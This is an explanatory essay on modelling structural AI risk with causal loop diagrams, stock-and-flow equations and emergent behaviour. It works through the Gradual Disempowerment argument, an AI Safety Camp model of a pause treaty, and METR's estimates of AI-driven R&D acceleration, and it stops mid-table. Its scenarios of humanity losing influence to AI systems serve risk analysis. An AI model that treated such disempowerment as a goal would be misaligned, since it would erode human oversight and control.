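A long prose argument is harder to turn into a diagram. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. All three serve people fairly well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy but more, they argue, because all three cannot run without human labour and thought. As AI replaces that labour and thought, they depend less on people, and a loss of human influence over one spreads to the others.

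The appendix to Kulveit and colleagues' paper lists six arrows, one in each direction between each pair of systems. Companies influence states through lobbying and campaign donations, for instance, and states influence culture through school curricula. None of the arrows has a sign, and none could, because a system such as "the economy" is not a quantity that can rise or fall. The arrows also lack signs because Kulveit and colleagues hold that the links between systems are "agnostic to human values". A state, for example, can use its control of the economy to protect its citizens or to seize their property.

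With narrower factors in place of the three systems, parts of the argument become loops:

| Loop | Arrows and signs | Minus arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | AI companies' revenue →(+) spending on lobbying and persuasion →(+) laws and attitudes that favour replacing workers →(+) share of work that AI does →(+) AI companies' revenue | 0, reinforcing |
| Skills | Expected automation →(−) investment in people's skills →(−) share of work that AI does →(+) expected automation | 2, reinforcing |
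| Taxes | Share of work that AI does →(−) share of tax revenue from people's work →(+) government's responsiveness to citizens →(+) legal protection for human jobs →(−) share of work that AI does | 2, reinforcing |

The first two loops follow the paper's text closely. In the tax loop, the step from AI's share of work to a less responsive government comes from the paper, which supports it with the example of states that live on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. The arrows through job protection are an inference from the paper's remark that people might try to use state power to preserve their economic position.

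A remedy can add balancing loops. If wages fall and the government pays people an income instead, lower household income leads to higher payments, which raise household income. This loop is balancing because it has one minus arrow. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens who live on state payments lose leverage over the state, which then becomes less accountable to them. A less accountable government might cut the payments. This second loop, from payments through dependence and accountability back to payments, also has one minus arrow, so it is balancing too, although the people receiving the payments would lose their protection. "Balancing" means only that a loop counteracts a change, whether or not the change was welcome.

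Several factors are hard to define. Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators that can rise or fall, including AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation as a proxy for how well people can understand it. Complexity is a doubtful proxy, because laws can grow longer for reasons unrelated to AI, and an AI assistant might make a long law easier to follow.

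The diagram needs at least two factors for "human economic power". In the milder scenario, people keep considerable wealth and may benefit from rapid growth while AI makes more and more of the economic decisions. AI adoption would then have a positive arrow to people's purchasing power and a negative arrow to their share of decisions. With a single factor, each side in an argument could cite only the effect that supports its view.

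"How well culture serves people" is worse, because culture shapes what people want. If AI-made entertainment gradually changed people's tastes until they preferred it, a measure based on satisfied preferences would rise, and the problem would appear solved. Kulveit and colleagues recognise this difficulty and reply that one can still study how cultural patterns affect human welfare. That is reasonable, but it replaces one factor with another, and people also disagree about how to measure welfare.

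A diagram also makes it easier to look for missing arrows. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios including this one, identifies their shared assumption that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. A diagram of such a scenario would have arrows leading out of AI capability but none leading back to it from the damage to society. One possible arrow starts from household spending, which Kulveit and colleagues put at about 70 percent of GDP in the United States. If AI replaces paid work, people buy less, AI companies' customers earn less, and investment in AI may slow, which would make a balancing loop. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that the economy might instead turn towards activity that serves AI systems and needs few human buyers. Whether the loop slows AI investment therefore depends largely on the arrow from household spending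 to AI companies' revenue.

### Which loop is stronger, and how fast

When reinforcing and balancing loops share a factor, the signs do not determine which way that factor will move. In the race example, suppose race pressure jumps by 10 points and the developer shortens its tests by two weeks. Each lost week adds 3 points of pressure by spurring on the rival and removes 2 points through incidents and regulation. Ignoring the law's direct effect on testing, the first trip around the loops adds 6 points and removes 4, for a net rise of 2. If regulators respond twice as strongly, the trip removes 8 points instead of 4, for a net fall of 2, even though every sign is the same.

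If the rival responds within three months and the regulator needs three years, pressure could keep climbing for years even when the regulator's response is stronger. The delay mark shows that regulation is slow but doesn't give the length of the delay.

The same problem arises when one factor affects another by two routes. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), an expert assessment funded by the German research ministry, mentions *rebound effects*, in which an efficiency gain leads people to use more of something. A more efficient chip needs less energy per task, which lowers total energy use, but it also makes each task cheaper, so people run more tasks, which raises total use. The arrows' signs alone don't show which effect is larger. Schön and colleagues report that Google's emissions were 51 percent higher in 2024 than in 2019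 despite efficiency improvements. A strong rebound could have contributed, but demand for AI might have grown just as much without the improvements.

### Why signs mislead when a flow feeds a stock

Many guides define a plus more simply than this section does, as meaning that the two quantities move in the same direction. Some diagrams replace plus and minus with the letters S and O, for "same" and "opposite". The same-direction definition fails when an arrow leads from a *flow*, the rate at which something fills or drains, into a *stock*, a quantity that accumulates.

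Richardson demonstrates the failure with a simplified model of an epidemic in which nobody recovers. The infection rate is a flow that moves people from the stock of susceptible people to the stock of sick people. Late in the epidemic, the infection rate falls, but the number of sick people keeps rising, more slowly, because each new infection still adds to the total. Under the "same direction" rule, the number of sick people should fall with the infection rate.

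The arrow from testing time to the rival's capability has the same flaw. Suppose the rival's capability starts at 100 on some index and gains 10 points a month while the home company keeps its tests short. After three months it stands at 130. The company then returns to longer tests, the rival relaxes a little, and its gain drops to 4 points a month, so after three more months the index is at 142. With short tests throughout, it would have been 160. The minus sign is correct under the careful definition, because longer tests left the rival's capability lower than it would otherwise have been. But someone who read the minus as "opposite direction" would have expected longer tests to reduce the rival's capability, when they only slowed its growth.

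An ordinary plus arrow doesn't show whether an effect can be reversed. When the arrow represents a flow into a stock, slowing the flow does not remove what has already accumulated. That takes an outflow, which may have different causes or may not exist. For example, developers can stop releasing a model's weights, but they can't retrieve the copies that people have downloaded.

The "than it would otherwise have been" wording makes the signs formally correct, but Richardson thinks it hides the real problem, which is that readers need to know which factors are stocks. He notes that every loop in a complete system dynamics model contains at least one stock, so the simple rule fails somewhere in nearly every accurate diagram. He prefers to keep plus and minus, read them as "adds to" and "subtracts from" where a flow enters a stock, and draw boxes around the obvious stocks. The Systems Thinker,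 a periodical that had adopted the letters, later published a recommendation to use plus and minus for the same reason. Boxes would be an easy way to improve maps of AI risk, because capability, public trust and the body of law all accumulate.

### The diagram as a hypothesis

Defenders of causal loop diagrams can accept all of this and reply that a diagram is a hypothesis to argue over. Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) give a version of this view in *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary*. They call people's beliefs about what causes a problem "causal theories", say these are always incomplete, and propose that people with different theories work on them together.

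The reply works well for individual arrows, which people can dispute one at a time. It works less well for the whole diagram, because a diagram with both reinforcing and balancing loops can accommodate almost any outcome. Its makers can attribute a rise in incidents to the reinforcing loop and a fall to the balancing loops. To make the whole diagram testable, they would have to say in advance which loop they expect to dominate and over what period, and that usually requires a simulation. *systems dynamics model for pausing ai* reports that starting directly in simulation software led to dead ends. The team made progress after writing out the feedback loops in plain English, while some members searched the research literature for evidence for and against each one.

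Modelers can test a single arrow without a simulation if they state what evidence would count against it. For example, if managers under a new testing law report more pressure from rivals than managers in a similar market without the law, the minus sign on the arrow from regulation to race pressure is probably wrong for the regulated market. The loop that was supposed to reduce race pressure may then be increasing it.

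## Stock-and-flow models: adding quantities and time

Unlike the signs on a causal loop diagram, a stock-and-flow model can show which loop is stronger and how fast each one works. For structural risk from AI, however, most of the numbers the model requires are guesses.

### Stocks, flows and auxiliary variables

The number of trained testers at a company is a *stock*, because it accumulates, and the number hired per month is a *flow* into it. If time stopped, one could still count the testers, but nobody would be joining or leaving.

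An *auxiliary variable* changes over time without accumulating. The number of models per tester is an example, because it can be calculated from the current numbers of models and testers without knowing its past values. A *constant*, such as the length of a training course, keeps the same value throughout a simulation.

Naugle, Langarudi and Clancy (2023), in *What is System Dynamics Modeling?*, explain why, as Richardson noted, every loop contains at least one stock. Suppose testing time and race pressure each depended on the other's value at the same instant. A change in either would immediately change it again, so one variable would need several values at once. A stock removes the contradiction because its present value depends on past inflows and outflows.

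### From a diagram to difference equations

To simulate the short balancing loop in the race diagram, which links regulation, testing time and incidents, a modeller has to replace each arrow with an equation. The numbers in this example are invented.

The only stock is M, the minimum number of weeks of testing that the law requires, which starts at 2. Companies test for two weeks longer than the law demands, and the number of incidents per year is 24 divided by the weeks of testing. Legislators add half a week to the requirement for each incident, and every year they let a quarter of the existing requirement lapse. This gives two auxiliary variables and a *difference equation*, which calculates a stock's next value from its present one:

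- testing time = M + 2
- incidents per year = 24 ÷ testing time
- M next year = M + 0.5 × incidents − 0.25 × M

The computer works through these lines for year 0, puts the new value of M back into the first line, and repeats.

| Year | Required weeks (M) | Testing time | Incidents per year | Weeks added | Weeks lapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 3.7 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
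| 2 | 5.2 | 7.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

The requirement levels off at 6 weeks, where the regulation added in response to three incidents a year equals the amount that lapses. The signs on the diagram were enough to predict that the loop would counteract a rise in incidents, but not that three a year would remain. If legislators halved their response to a quarter of a week per incident, the requirement would level off at 4 weeks and incidents would rise by a third, to four a year.

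Naugle and colleagues point out that system dynamics treats time as continuous, so the steps are an approximation. With half-year steps, M is about 4.0 after one year instead of 4.5, and the exact value is about 3.7. M settles at 6 weeks in all three cases. Modellers usually shorten the step until the results stop changing.

### The AI Safety Camp model of a pause

AI Safety Camp is an online programme in which teams spend three months on a safety project. For the 2026 programme, Will Petillo proposed a system dynamics model of routes to an international treaty pausing AI development. Petillo promised insights for the campaign group PauseAI and its allies, but the project did not assume that a treaty was the best intervention. Petillo and three teammates described the result that June in *systems dynamics model for pausing ai*.

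The team began with plain-English summaries of feedback loops, which they call *causal stories*. In one, AI progress makes the economy depend on AI companies, the companies use their money to lobby against a pause, and progress continues. Each story needed support from research and had to concern governance that limits AI capabilities. The team added a factor to the model only if it helped complete a loop in one of the stories. Restricting the factors this way kept the project manageable, but it also means the model can be used to assess whether a pause would happen, not whether it would be good. For instance, if a pause delayed a useful medicine, the delay would appear in the model only if it affected regulation.

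When a simulation produced an outcome that seemed implausible, the team rechecked the logic behind it. This helps catch mistakes, but it could also remove a surprising result that was correct. It also makes a plausible-looking curve weak evidence for the model, because the team would have revised the model if the curve had looked wrong. Forrester could compare his General Electric model with past swings in employment, but there is no record of an international AI pause to use for such a comparison.

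The model has three nested layers. *Reality* contains the technology and the market. It feeds into *perception*, which covers present and future harms, and perception feeds into *response*, where industry lobbying, activism and public concern shape domestic and international regulation. An arrow from response back to reality closes the circle, because regulation limits the growth of capabilities. Four groups of core loops run through these layers:

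| Group | What happens |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Each advance brings better research tools and more investment, which speed up the next advance |
| Safety research | Better AI gives safety researchers better tools and more advanced systems to study, but the systems also become harder to control |
| Harm and regulation | Advances harm people now and raise future risk, the public grows angry, and regulation limits further advances |
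| Politics | Activists speed up the conversion of harm into regulation, and vested interests obstruct it |

The team describes safety research as a balancing loop that runs against the capabilities loop. Safety research counteracts the danger from capabilities, but it may also speed up capabilities themselves. If it prevents harm, the public has less reason to demand regulation, and capabilities grow faster. This chain is reinforcing because it contains two minus arrows in the model, one from safety research to harm and one from regulation to capabilities. This does not make safety research a bad idea, but someone who wants a pause and someone who wants safe AI could value the same link differently.

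### What a scale from 0 to 1 leaves out

To simplify the mathematics, the team put everything on a scale from 0 to 1. For capabilities, 1 means "full AGI" (artificial general intelligence), at which point many of the model's assumptions no longer hold.

This defines the top of the scale but not the spacing below it. Suppose four successive AI systems score 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, so capabilities appear to grow exponentially. Another team could keep the same ranking but score the systems 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which would make growth appear linear. Unless some measurement determines the spacing, the claim that capabilities grow exponentially depends partly on the choice of scale.

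The scale also averages out individual events. As the team acknowledges, public anger tends to follow major incidents that make headlines at unpredictable times, but the model uses a smooth "incident rate". One disaster of size 1 every ten years has the same average as a steady harm of 0.1 a year. If legislators act only when the harm in a single year exceeds 0.5, only the disaster leads to a law. A simulation that uses only the average cannot distinguish the two cases.

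### Loss and delay between an incident and a law

The team's main finding is that many steps lie between an advance in AI and a law that responds to it, and that each step takes time and loses some of the public concern. People have to hear about an incident and care about it, their anger has to become political pressure, and legislators have to act on that pressure. Because the losses multiply and the delays add up, five steps that each take six months and pass on 80 percent of the concern would leave about 33 percent of it by the time legislators decide, two and a half years later.

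Anything that greatly reduces loss or delay is therefore valuable. The team suggests that transparency bills such as the AI Risk Evaluation Act in the United States may seem too mild to matter but could be important if they help governments respond sooner. It considers *gain*, where a step's output is larger than its input, even more important. For example, the public might react strongly to a small incident because of what it implies about the future, or politicians might do more than voters demand. If one of the five steps passed on 150 percent instead of 80, the share that arrived would rise from 33 to 61 percent, though the same gain would amplify a mistaken alarm just as much.

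Researchers could measure some of these losses and delays. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had staff working at Anthropic from August to October 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published that judgement on 5 November, sixteen weeks after 15 July. It was free to share its overall conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

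In this case, information took about four months to get from the developer to the public and lost much of its detail, even though the observers had unusually good access. One case cannot establish a typical delay, but it is a better starting point than a guess. The AI Safety Camp team has not yet done a sensitivity analysis, which would show whether its findings hold under reasonable changes to such numbers.

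### When a limiter can stop growth

The team's most exact result comes from a separate, much smaller model, in which a *capacity* reinforces its own growth and a *limiter*, such as regulation, holds it back. *systems dynamics model for pausing ai* says the outcome depends on how quickly the gap between capacity and limiter produces more limiter, compared with how quickly capacity accelerates. The equations below are reconstructed from that verbal description, and the team's own file may set up the variables differently.

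Let C be capacity and L the limiter, both stocks in the same units, and let G = C − L be the gap between them. Then

dC/dt = a(C − L)

dL/dt = b(C − L)

Here a is the yearly rate at which capacity would grow with no limiter, and b is the yearly rate at which the gap produces new limiter. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

dG/dt = (a − b)G

so the gap at time t is G₀e^((a−b)t), where G₀ is the gap at the start. Putting this into the first equation and adding up the growth from a starting capacity C₀ gives, whenever a and b differ,

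C(t) = C₀ + aG₀(e^((a−b)t) − 1)/(a − b)

There are three possible outcomes:

- If b is smaller than a, the gap widens and capacity grows exponentially.
- If b equals a, the gap stays the same and capacity grows in a straight line, by aG₀ a year.
- If b is larger than a, the gap closes and capacity levels off at C₀ + aG₀/(b − a).

These match the outcomes that the team reports. With C₀ = 1, no limiter at the start and a = 0.5, the equations give these values for capacity:

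| Limiter rate b | Year 3 | Year 10 | Year 30 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.7 | 9.6 | 96.4 | None |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 6.0 | 16.0 | None |
| 0.6 | 2.3 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6 |
| 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

In year 3, the values in the first three rows are close together, although one row leads to a ceiling and another to exponential growth. With noisy data, an observer could easily mistake one for the other. The ceiling rises steeply as b approaches a. Reducing b from 1 to 0.6 triples the ceiling, and reducing it further to 0.5 removes the ceiling.

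In the larger model, losses between an incident and a law would make b smaller. Suppose b would be 1 if no concern were lost. Five steps that each pass on 80 percent reduce it to 0.33, below the growth rate of 0.5, so capacity grows without limit. Removing one step raises b only to 0.41, still too low. If one of the five steps instead passes on 150 percent, b becomes 0.61 and capacity levels off at about 5.4. With these numbers, the team is right that gain matters more than removing a single loss.

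This result depends heavily on the assumption that the limiter never weakens. Suppose it erodes by 10 percent a year, as regulation might if agencies lost staff or companies found loopholes. The second equation becomes dL/dt = b(C − L) − 0.1L, and capacity no longer levels off for any value of b. At the old ceiling, the gap between capacity and the limiter was zero, so nothing was adding to the limiter. Now erosion keeps reopening that gap, and capacity grows whenever there is a gap. With b = 1, capacity reaches about 14.5 in year 30 instead of 2, and it is still growing by nearly 8 percent a year. A stronger response slows this growth but cannot stop it. The equations also assume that the limiter responds without delay, and adding a delay can change the outcome again.

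### How strongly capabilities feed on themselves

The growth rate *a* represents the loop in which AI helps people build better AI. Two assessments from autumn 2026 give different impressions of how strong that loop is.

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The 95 percent confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up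 the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change.

The loop's contribution is more uncertain than the headline figure. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI adds 0.72 times the old pace. At the same share, AI would add 0.08 times the old pace if progress is 1.1 times as fast and 1.52 times if it is 2.9 times as fast. The highest value is 19 times the lowest, before allowing for error in the 80 percent.

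Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research and development, although AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. Both findings can be true because the parts that AI does not speed up limit the total gain. If AI makes a fifth of the work ten times as fast, the whole project takes 82 percent of the original time, a speed-up of only 1.2 times. If AI does the same for half the work, the speed-up is 1.8 times. Anthropic may have automated a larger share than Google, or the two assessments may have measured different things. Google was assessing itself, while METR was an outside evaluator whose evidence Anthropic could redact.

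Even an exact figure for one year would not show how the loop will behave later. Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on some index and now gain 20. That doubling could be a one-off boost from AI tools, in which case the models will gain another 40 points over the next two years, or the pace could keep doubling every year, in which case they will gain 120.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the second possibility seriously, noting that METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns. He says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, less than a year away. The lack of a visible bottleneck is evidence for a strong loop, but it is less informative about research that has no clear right answer because, as Lorica notes, much of METR's evidence comes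 from tasks that have one. Further measurements may not settle the matter quickly, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

The evidence therefore supports a plus sign on the capabilities loop, at least at Anthropic, but does not determine the loop's strength, which can change the outcome of the capacity-limiter model. If the index behaves like the logarithm of capability, doubling its slope doubles *a*. With *b* at 0.6, raising *a* from 0.5 to 1 replaces a ceiling of 6 with exponential growth. The same rules that were strong enough before the acceleration would be too weak after it.

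### Whether the numbers make guesses look settled

Critics of system dynamics have long objected that precise numbers make poorly understood concepts look settled. A graph in which "public grievance" climbs from 0.42 to 0.57 looks like recorded data, even if nobody has measured public grievance or agreed on what it is. The AI Safety Camp team calls this the "reification trap" and replies that being specific is different from being confident. As the model developed, the team became aware of more things it did not know, and it grew uncomfortable with unexamined assumptions once it had to make them precise enough for a calculation.

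That account is convincing for people who build a model, since anyone who has to choose between 0 and 10 percent for the yearly erosion of a law soon realises how little they know about it. But the objection mainly concerns the audience, who see the curves without having made the choices. The team designed the adjustable settings chiefly for activist organisations and policymakers. To keep the model readable, it hid some of the logic in code and offered only some parameters as settings. Users can easily change a number but are less likely to notice that the model lacks an outflow. In the capacity-limiter example, adding one outflow changed the result more than reducing b from 1 to 0.6 did.

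Naugle and colleagues accept that a model may present an untested theory or one expert's view, as long as its makers identify that purpose and limit its use accordingly. They warn that a model can mislead people when its makers do not discuss where its causal structure comes from and how confident they are in it. The AI Safety Camp team meets much of this standard. It calls the results of such modelling "somewhat arbitrary", uses the simulation mainly to check consistency, and sees the model primarily as an educational resource. It is less careful when it suggests that the speed and transparency of incident response are "among the highest-leverage governance variables in the model", since such a ranking depends on the model's numbers as well as its causal links.

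Modellers can reduce the danger by publishing a range of curves instead of one, since few readers would mistake a range for a settled forecast. For example, with b at 0.6 and a anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, a graph of the capacity-limiter model would have to include curves with ceilings of 2 and 6, and one that grows without limit.

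## Emergent behaviour: what appears only when the loops run together

Changing a number in the capacity-limiter model raises, lowers or removes the ceiling on capacity. If the limiter responds late, capacity may instead swing up and down by larger and larger amounts. Neither of the model's two equations produces swings by itself, so the swings are an example of *emergent behaviour*, meaning behaviour of the whole system that no single link or part shows.

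Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, use "emergent" for phenomena that arise at the level of a whole system from smaller-scale interactions within it. A modeller can test for this by running each link with everything else fixed, then running all the links together. A pattern is emergent if it appears only in the joint run and disappears when the modeller cuts one of the links. In the delayed capacity-limiter model, capacity grows exponentially if the limiter stays fixed, and the limiter rises in a straight line if the gap between them stays fixed, so swings appear only when both links run together.

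This test does not depend on whether the behaviour surprises anyone. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) quotes Herbert Simon's 1962 definition of a complex system, in which it is "not a trivial matter to infer the properties of the whole". What counts as trivial depends on who is inferring. The swings are emergent even though a mathematician can calculate exactly when they begin. If an unexpected scandal lowers public trust, the drop is not emergent, because a single link is enough to produce it.

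Kolt and colleagues also call abilities emergent when they appear suddenly in a single AI model as it gets larger, which they compare to water freezing. Their early example is GPT-3, which in 2020 could learn a new task from a few demonstrations, although smaller models with a similar structure could not. Such an ability may well be emergent relative to the parts of the neural network. On a map of structural risk, however, the whole AI model is one contributor to a factor such as "capability", and the new ability is a jump in that factor. The emergent behaviour that matters for the map is how developers, governments and the public then affect each other.

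### Overshoot, oscillation, tipping and lock-in

*Overshoot* occurs when a balancing loop responds late to a growing quantity. The quantity passes the level where it will eventually settle because the loop is still responding to an earlier, smaller value. *Oscillation* has the same loop structure, but the late correction is large enough to push the quantity too far the other way, which triggers another correction. Employment at General Electric's factories oscillated in this way.

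*Tipping* needs a reinforcing loop and limits that stop it at either end. Suppose ten AI developers decide each year whether to publish their safety tests, and each publishes only if at least six of the ten did so the year before. If six publish this year, all ten will publish from next year on, but if only five do, none will. Both outcomes are stable, and every firm follows the same rule in both. When exactly six firms are publishing, the group will end up with none publishing if one of them withdraws.

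The example also shows *lock-in*, in which a state persists after its cause has gone. If the firm that withdrew starts publishing again, it will be the only one, so under its own rule it will stop the following year. For publishing to last, six firms would have to start together. Lock-in can also come from a stock that has no outflow, such as the number of downloaded copies of an AI model.

Arnscheidt and colleagues picture such a system as a ball on a landscape of hills and valleys. Balancing loops return the ball to the bottom of its valley after a small push.

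### How late the limiter can be

In the capacity-limiter model, the gap G is capacity minus the limiter. Suppose the limiter now responds to the gap as it was τ years ago, perhaps because legislators are working from old reports. Then

dG/dt = aG(t) − bG(t − τ)

To find the delay at which swings neither grow nor fade, one can try the solution G(t) = cos(ωt), where ω sets how fast the gap swings. It satisfies the equation only if

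b cos(ωτ) = a

b sin(ωτ) = ω

Squaring both lines and adding them gives ω = √(b² − a²), and the first line then gives the critical delay:

τ = arccos(a/b) / √(b² − a²)

With a = 0.5 and b = 1 per year, the critical delay is about 1.2 years. Swings fade if the delay is shorter and grow if it is longer. At the critical delay, the peaks are about 7.3 years apart. The table shows capacity when it starts at 1, with no limiter and no earlier gap for the limiter to respond to.

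| Delay | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 year | 2.4 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 2 years | 2.7 | 4.1 | 5.8 | 4.7 | −2.9 |

With a one-year delay, capacity overshoots and then settles at 2, the same ceiling as before. With a two-year delay it never settles, and by year 8 it is negative, which is impossible. The equations are linear, so nothing in them stops a swing from growing. They also make capacity shrink whenever the limiter exceeds it, as if regulators could remove abilities that AI systems already have. If regulation could halt capacity growth but not reverse it, capacity would stay at or above its first peak, about 2.6 with a one-year delay and 5.8 with a two-year delay. The illustration is therefore better evidence that delay is harmful than that AI capabilities will rise and fall in cycles.

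A stronger response makes the delay problem worse. Doubling b to 2 lowers the ceiling from 2 to 1.3 if there is no delay, but it also cuts the critical delay from 1.2 years to about 0.7. A regulator with a one-year delay would therefore turn fading swings into growing ones by doubling the response.

### Complexity theory's advice to regulators

Kolt and colleagues draw on the study of ecosystems, pandemics and financial markets to recommend that governments prepare to act early and on a large scale, adapt as conditions change, and choose risk thresholds that suit complex systems. They argue that the case for a strong measure can weaken over time, even as evidence accumulates. Closing a border, for example, may contain a disease in its first weeks but achieve little once it has spread. They also criticise the European Union's AI Act for defining systemic risk by "actual or reasonably foreseeable"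 effects, because it is hard to foresee cascades through connected systems, such as when a power cut disables internet services and this causes further power cuts.

The delay calculation supports the advice to act early but complicates the advice to adapt. A regulator who keeps adjusting the rules in response to information creates a balancing loop, and if that information is out of date, larger adjustments can destabilise the system. Kolt and colleagues note that the AI Act and similar frameworks allow for revision without specifying what information should prompt it. They don't think this is necessarily a defect, because detailed rules cannot anticipate every contingency. But agreeing in advance on a few measurements that would trigger a review could avoid months of argument and so shorten the delay in the loop.

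Someone has to write down a particular model to establish which loops AI governance has and how strong they are, because a resemblance to pandemics or markets does not establish either.

### A model of trust and controversy

*Stability of AI Governance Systems* (Lai, Liang and Huang, 2026) models public trust in AI systems that governments use for decisions such as allocating welfare. Each simulated person's trust depends on their contacts' trust and their own initial view, and it falls when there is controversy. Controversies trigger further controversies, and the memory of them fades gradually. Lai and colleagues also assume that higher trust makes controversy more intense, because people pay more attention when a system they rely on fails.

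In simulations by Lai and colleagues, whether a controversy dies out depends almost entirely on two numbers: the share of past controversy that remains in memory each period, and the amount of new controversy each unit generates. If half remains and each unit generates 0.4 more, about 90 percent carries over, and a shock halves in roughly seven periods. If half still remains but each unit generates 0.55, controversy grows by about 5 percent a period. With half remaining, they locate the boundary between decline and growth at about 0.50, where the two numbers add up to 1.

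Lai and colleagues conclude that a high-trust society can be fragile and a low-trust one stable, because people's initial level of trust doesn't appear in the stability condition. This is true of linear equations in general. If distrustful people noticed new failures more quickly, stability could depend on the level of trust. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out tipping and has not been fitted to data.

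The collapse they simulated also fails the link-cutting test. When they removed the effect of trust on controversy, the simulated system moved slightly closer to instability, so controversy's feedback on itself is enough to explain the collapse. The equations can also produce swings that need both links, in which controversy lowers trust, low trust reduces attention and trust then recovers. These swings require a much stronger link from trust to controversy than the simulations used.

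### A model of AI review in science funding

Ray (2026), in *The Evolutionary Dynamics of AI, Politicization, Contestation, and Trust in Science Funding*, models an agency that turns to AI when scientists come to see its decisions as political. Scientists can refuse to review proposals, flood the agency with proposals, do both or carry on as normal. Members of the public can accept AI review, reject it or sue. People tend to copy whoever is doing better, while the agency adjusts its use of AI and the fees it pays reviewers. The scenario is hypothetical, since the two main American science agencies prohibit AI in peer review.

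In the baseline run, every scientist ends up sending extra proposals, and the load rises to 2.5 times its normal level. Human reviewers can handle the normal load, and using AI at its permitted maximum raises that capacity by about 60 percent. The agency therefore receives 1.57 times as many proposals as it can process. Public acceptance collapses, and the agency's legitimacy falls to zero.

Ray then simulates a *transparent rollout*, in which public acceptance rebuilds the legitimacy of AI review about twice as fast, as it might if the agency consulted people and explained the system. Legitimacy recovers completely, but the overload stays at 1.57 because scientists still benefit from sending extra proposals, however much the public trusts the agency.

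The model also has a tipping point. With every other setting at its baseline, legitimacy recovers if 7 percent of scientists initially refuse to review and collapses if 20 percent do. At 45 percent, refusal spreads to everyone.

The predicted overload is less certain than the recovery of legitimacy, because it depends on how much work AI can do. Ray calculates that the backlog would clear if AI at full deployment could handle about 1.8 times as many proposals as all human reviewers combined, which may not be difficult for software if only speed matters. Limits on applications could also help. The US National Institutes of Health now allows each lead researcher six a year, because AI has made proposals easier to produce, but Ray doubts that such caps would be enough.

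### Which loop is producing the behaviour

When several loops run together, it is useful to know which of them is responsible for what the system is doing now. In Schoenberg, Davidsen and Eberlein's *Understanding model behavior using loops that matter* (2019), a loop or group of loops is *dominant* if it accounts for at least half of the change across all the stocks over a chosen period. Modellers used to judge this by experience or with advanced linear algebra. The "Loops That Matter" method needs only the values from an ordinary simulation:

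1. For each link, calculate how much the effect would have changed if only that cause had changed. Divide the size of this by the size of the actual change, and give the result the link's sign.
2. Multiply the link scores around each loop.
3. Divide each loop's score by the total size of all the loop scores, which gives what Schoenberg (2019), in *LoopX*, calls the relative loop score.

In the capacity-limiter model without a delay, with a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, capacity grows at 0.5 a year and the limiter at 0.4 when the gap is 1, so the gap widens at 0.1 a year. Capacity alone would widen it five times as fast, so the link from capacity to the gap scores 5. The limiter alone would narrow it at 0.4 a year, so its link scores −4. Every other link is the only cause of change in its target and scores 1. Ignoring signs, the reinforcing loop therefore has 5/9 of the total score, or 56 percent, and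 capacity grows exponentially. If b is 0.6, the scores are 5 and −6, the balancing loop has 55 percent, and capacity levels off.

The ranking can depend on how the modeller writes the equations. If the gap is not a separate variable and each stock directly affects the growth of both stocks, a third loop runs from capacity to the limiter and back. With b = 0.4, this balancing loop scores 5 × −4 = −20 and accounts for 69 percent of the total, although capacity is still growing exponentially. Rewriting the equations therefore changes the ranking in this case, which Schoenberg and colleagues thought unlikely.

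Large models have too many loops to score them all. *Finding the Loops that Matter* (2020) reports 43,722,744 loops in Urban Dynamics, Forrester's model of a city, so the software has to search for the important ones. A dominant loop may also not be the best place to intervene, because a constant always scores zero, even if changing it would transform the outcome.

### Cross-impact balance and the Polycrisis Core Model

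*Cross-impact balance*, which the German scholar Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle developed in the early 2000s, identifies combinations of states of affairs that support each other. It needs only judgements about whether one state promotes or inhibits another, whereas a simulation needs an equation for every link.

In this invented example, the race between AI developers is fierce or mild, safety tests are short or long, and the law is weak or strong. A positive score promotes the state at the top of the column and inhibits the opposite state by the same amount.

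| Present state | Fierce race | Short tests | Weak law |
|---|---|---|---|
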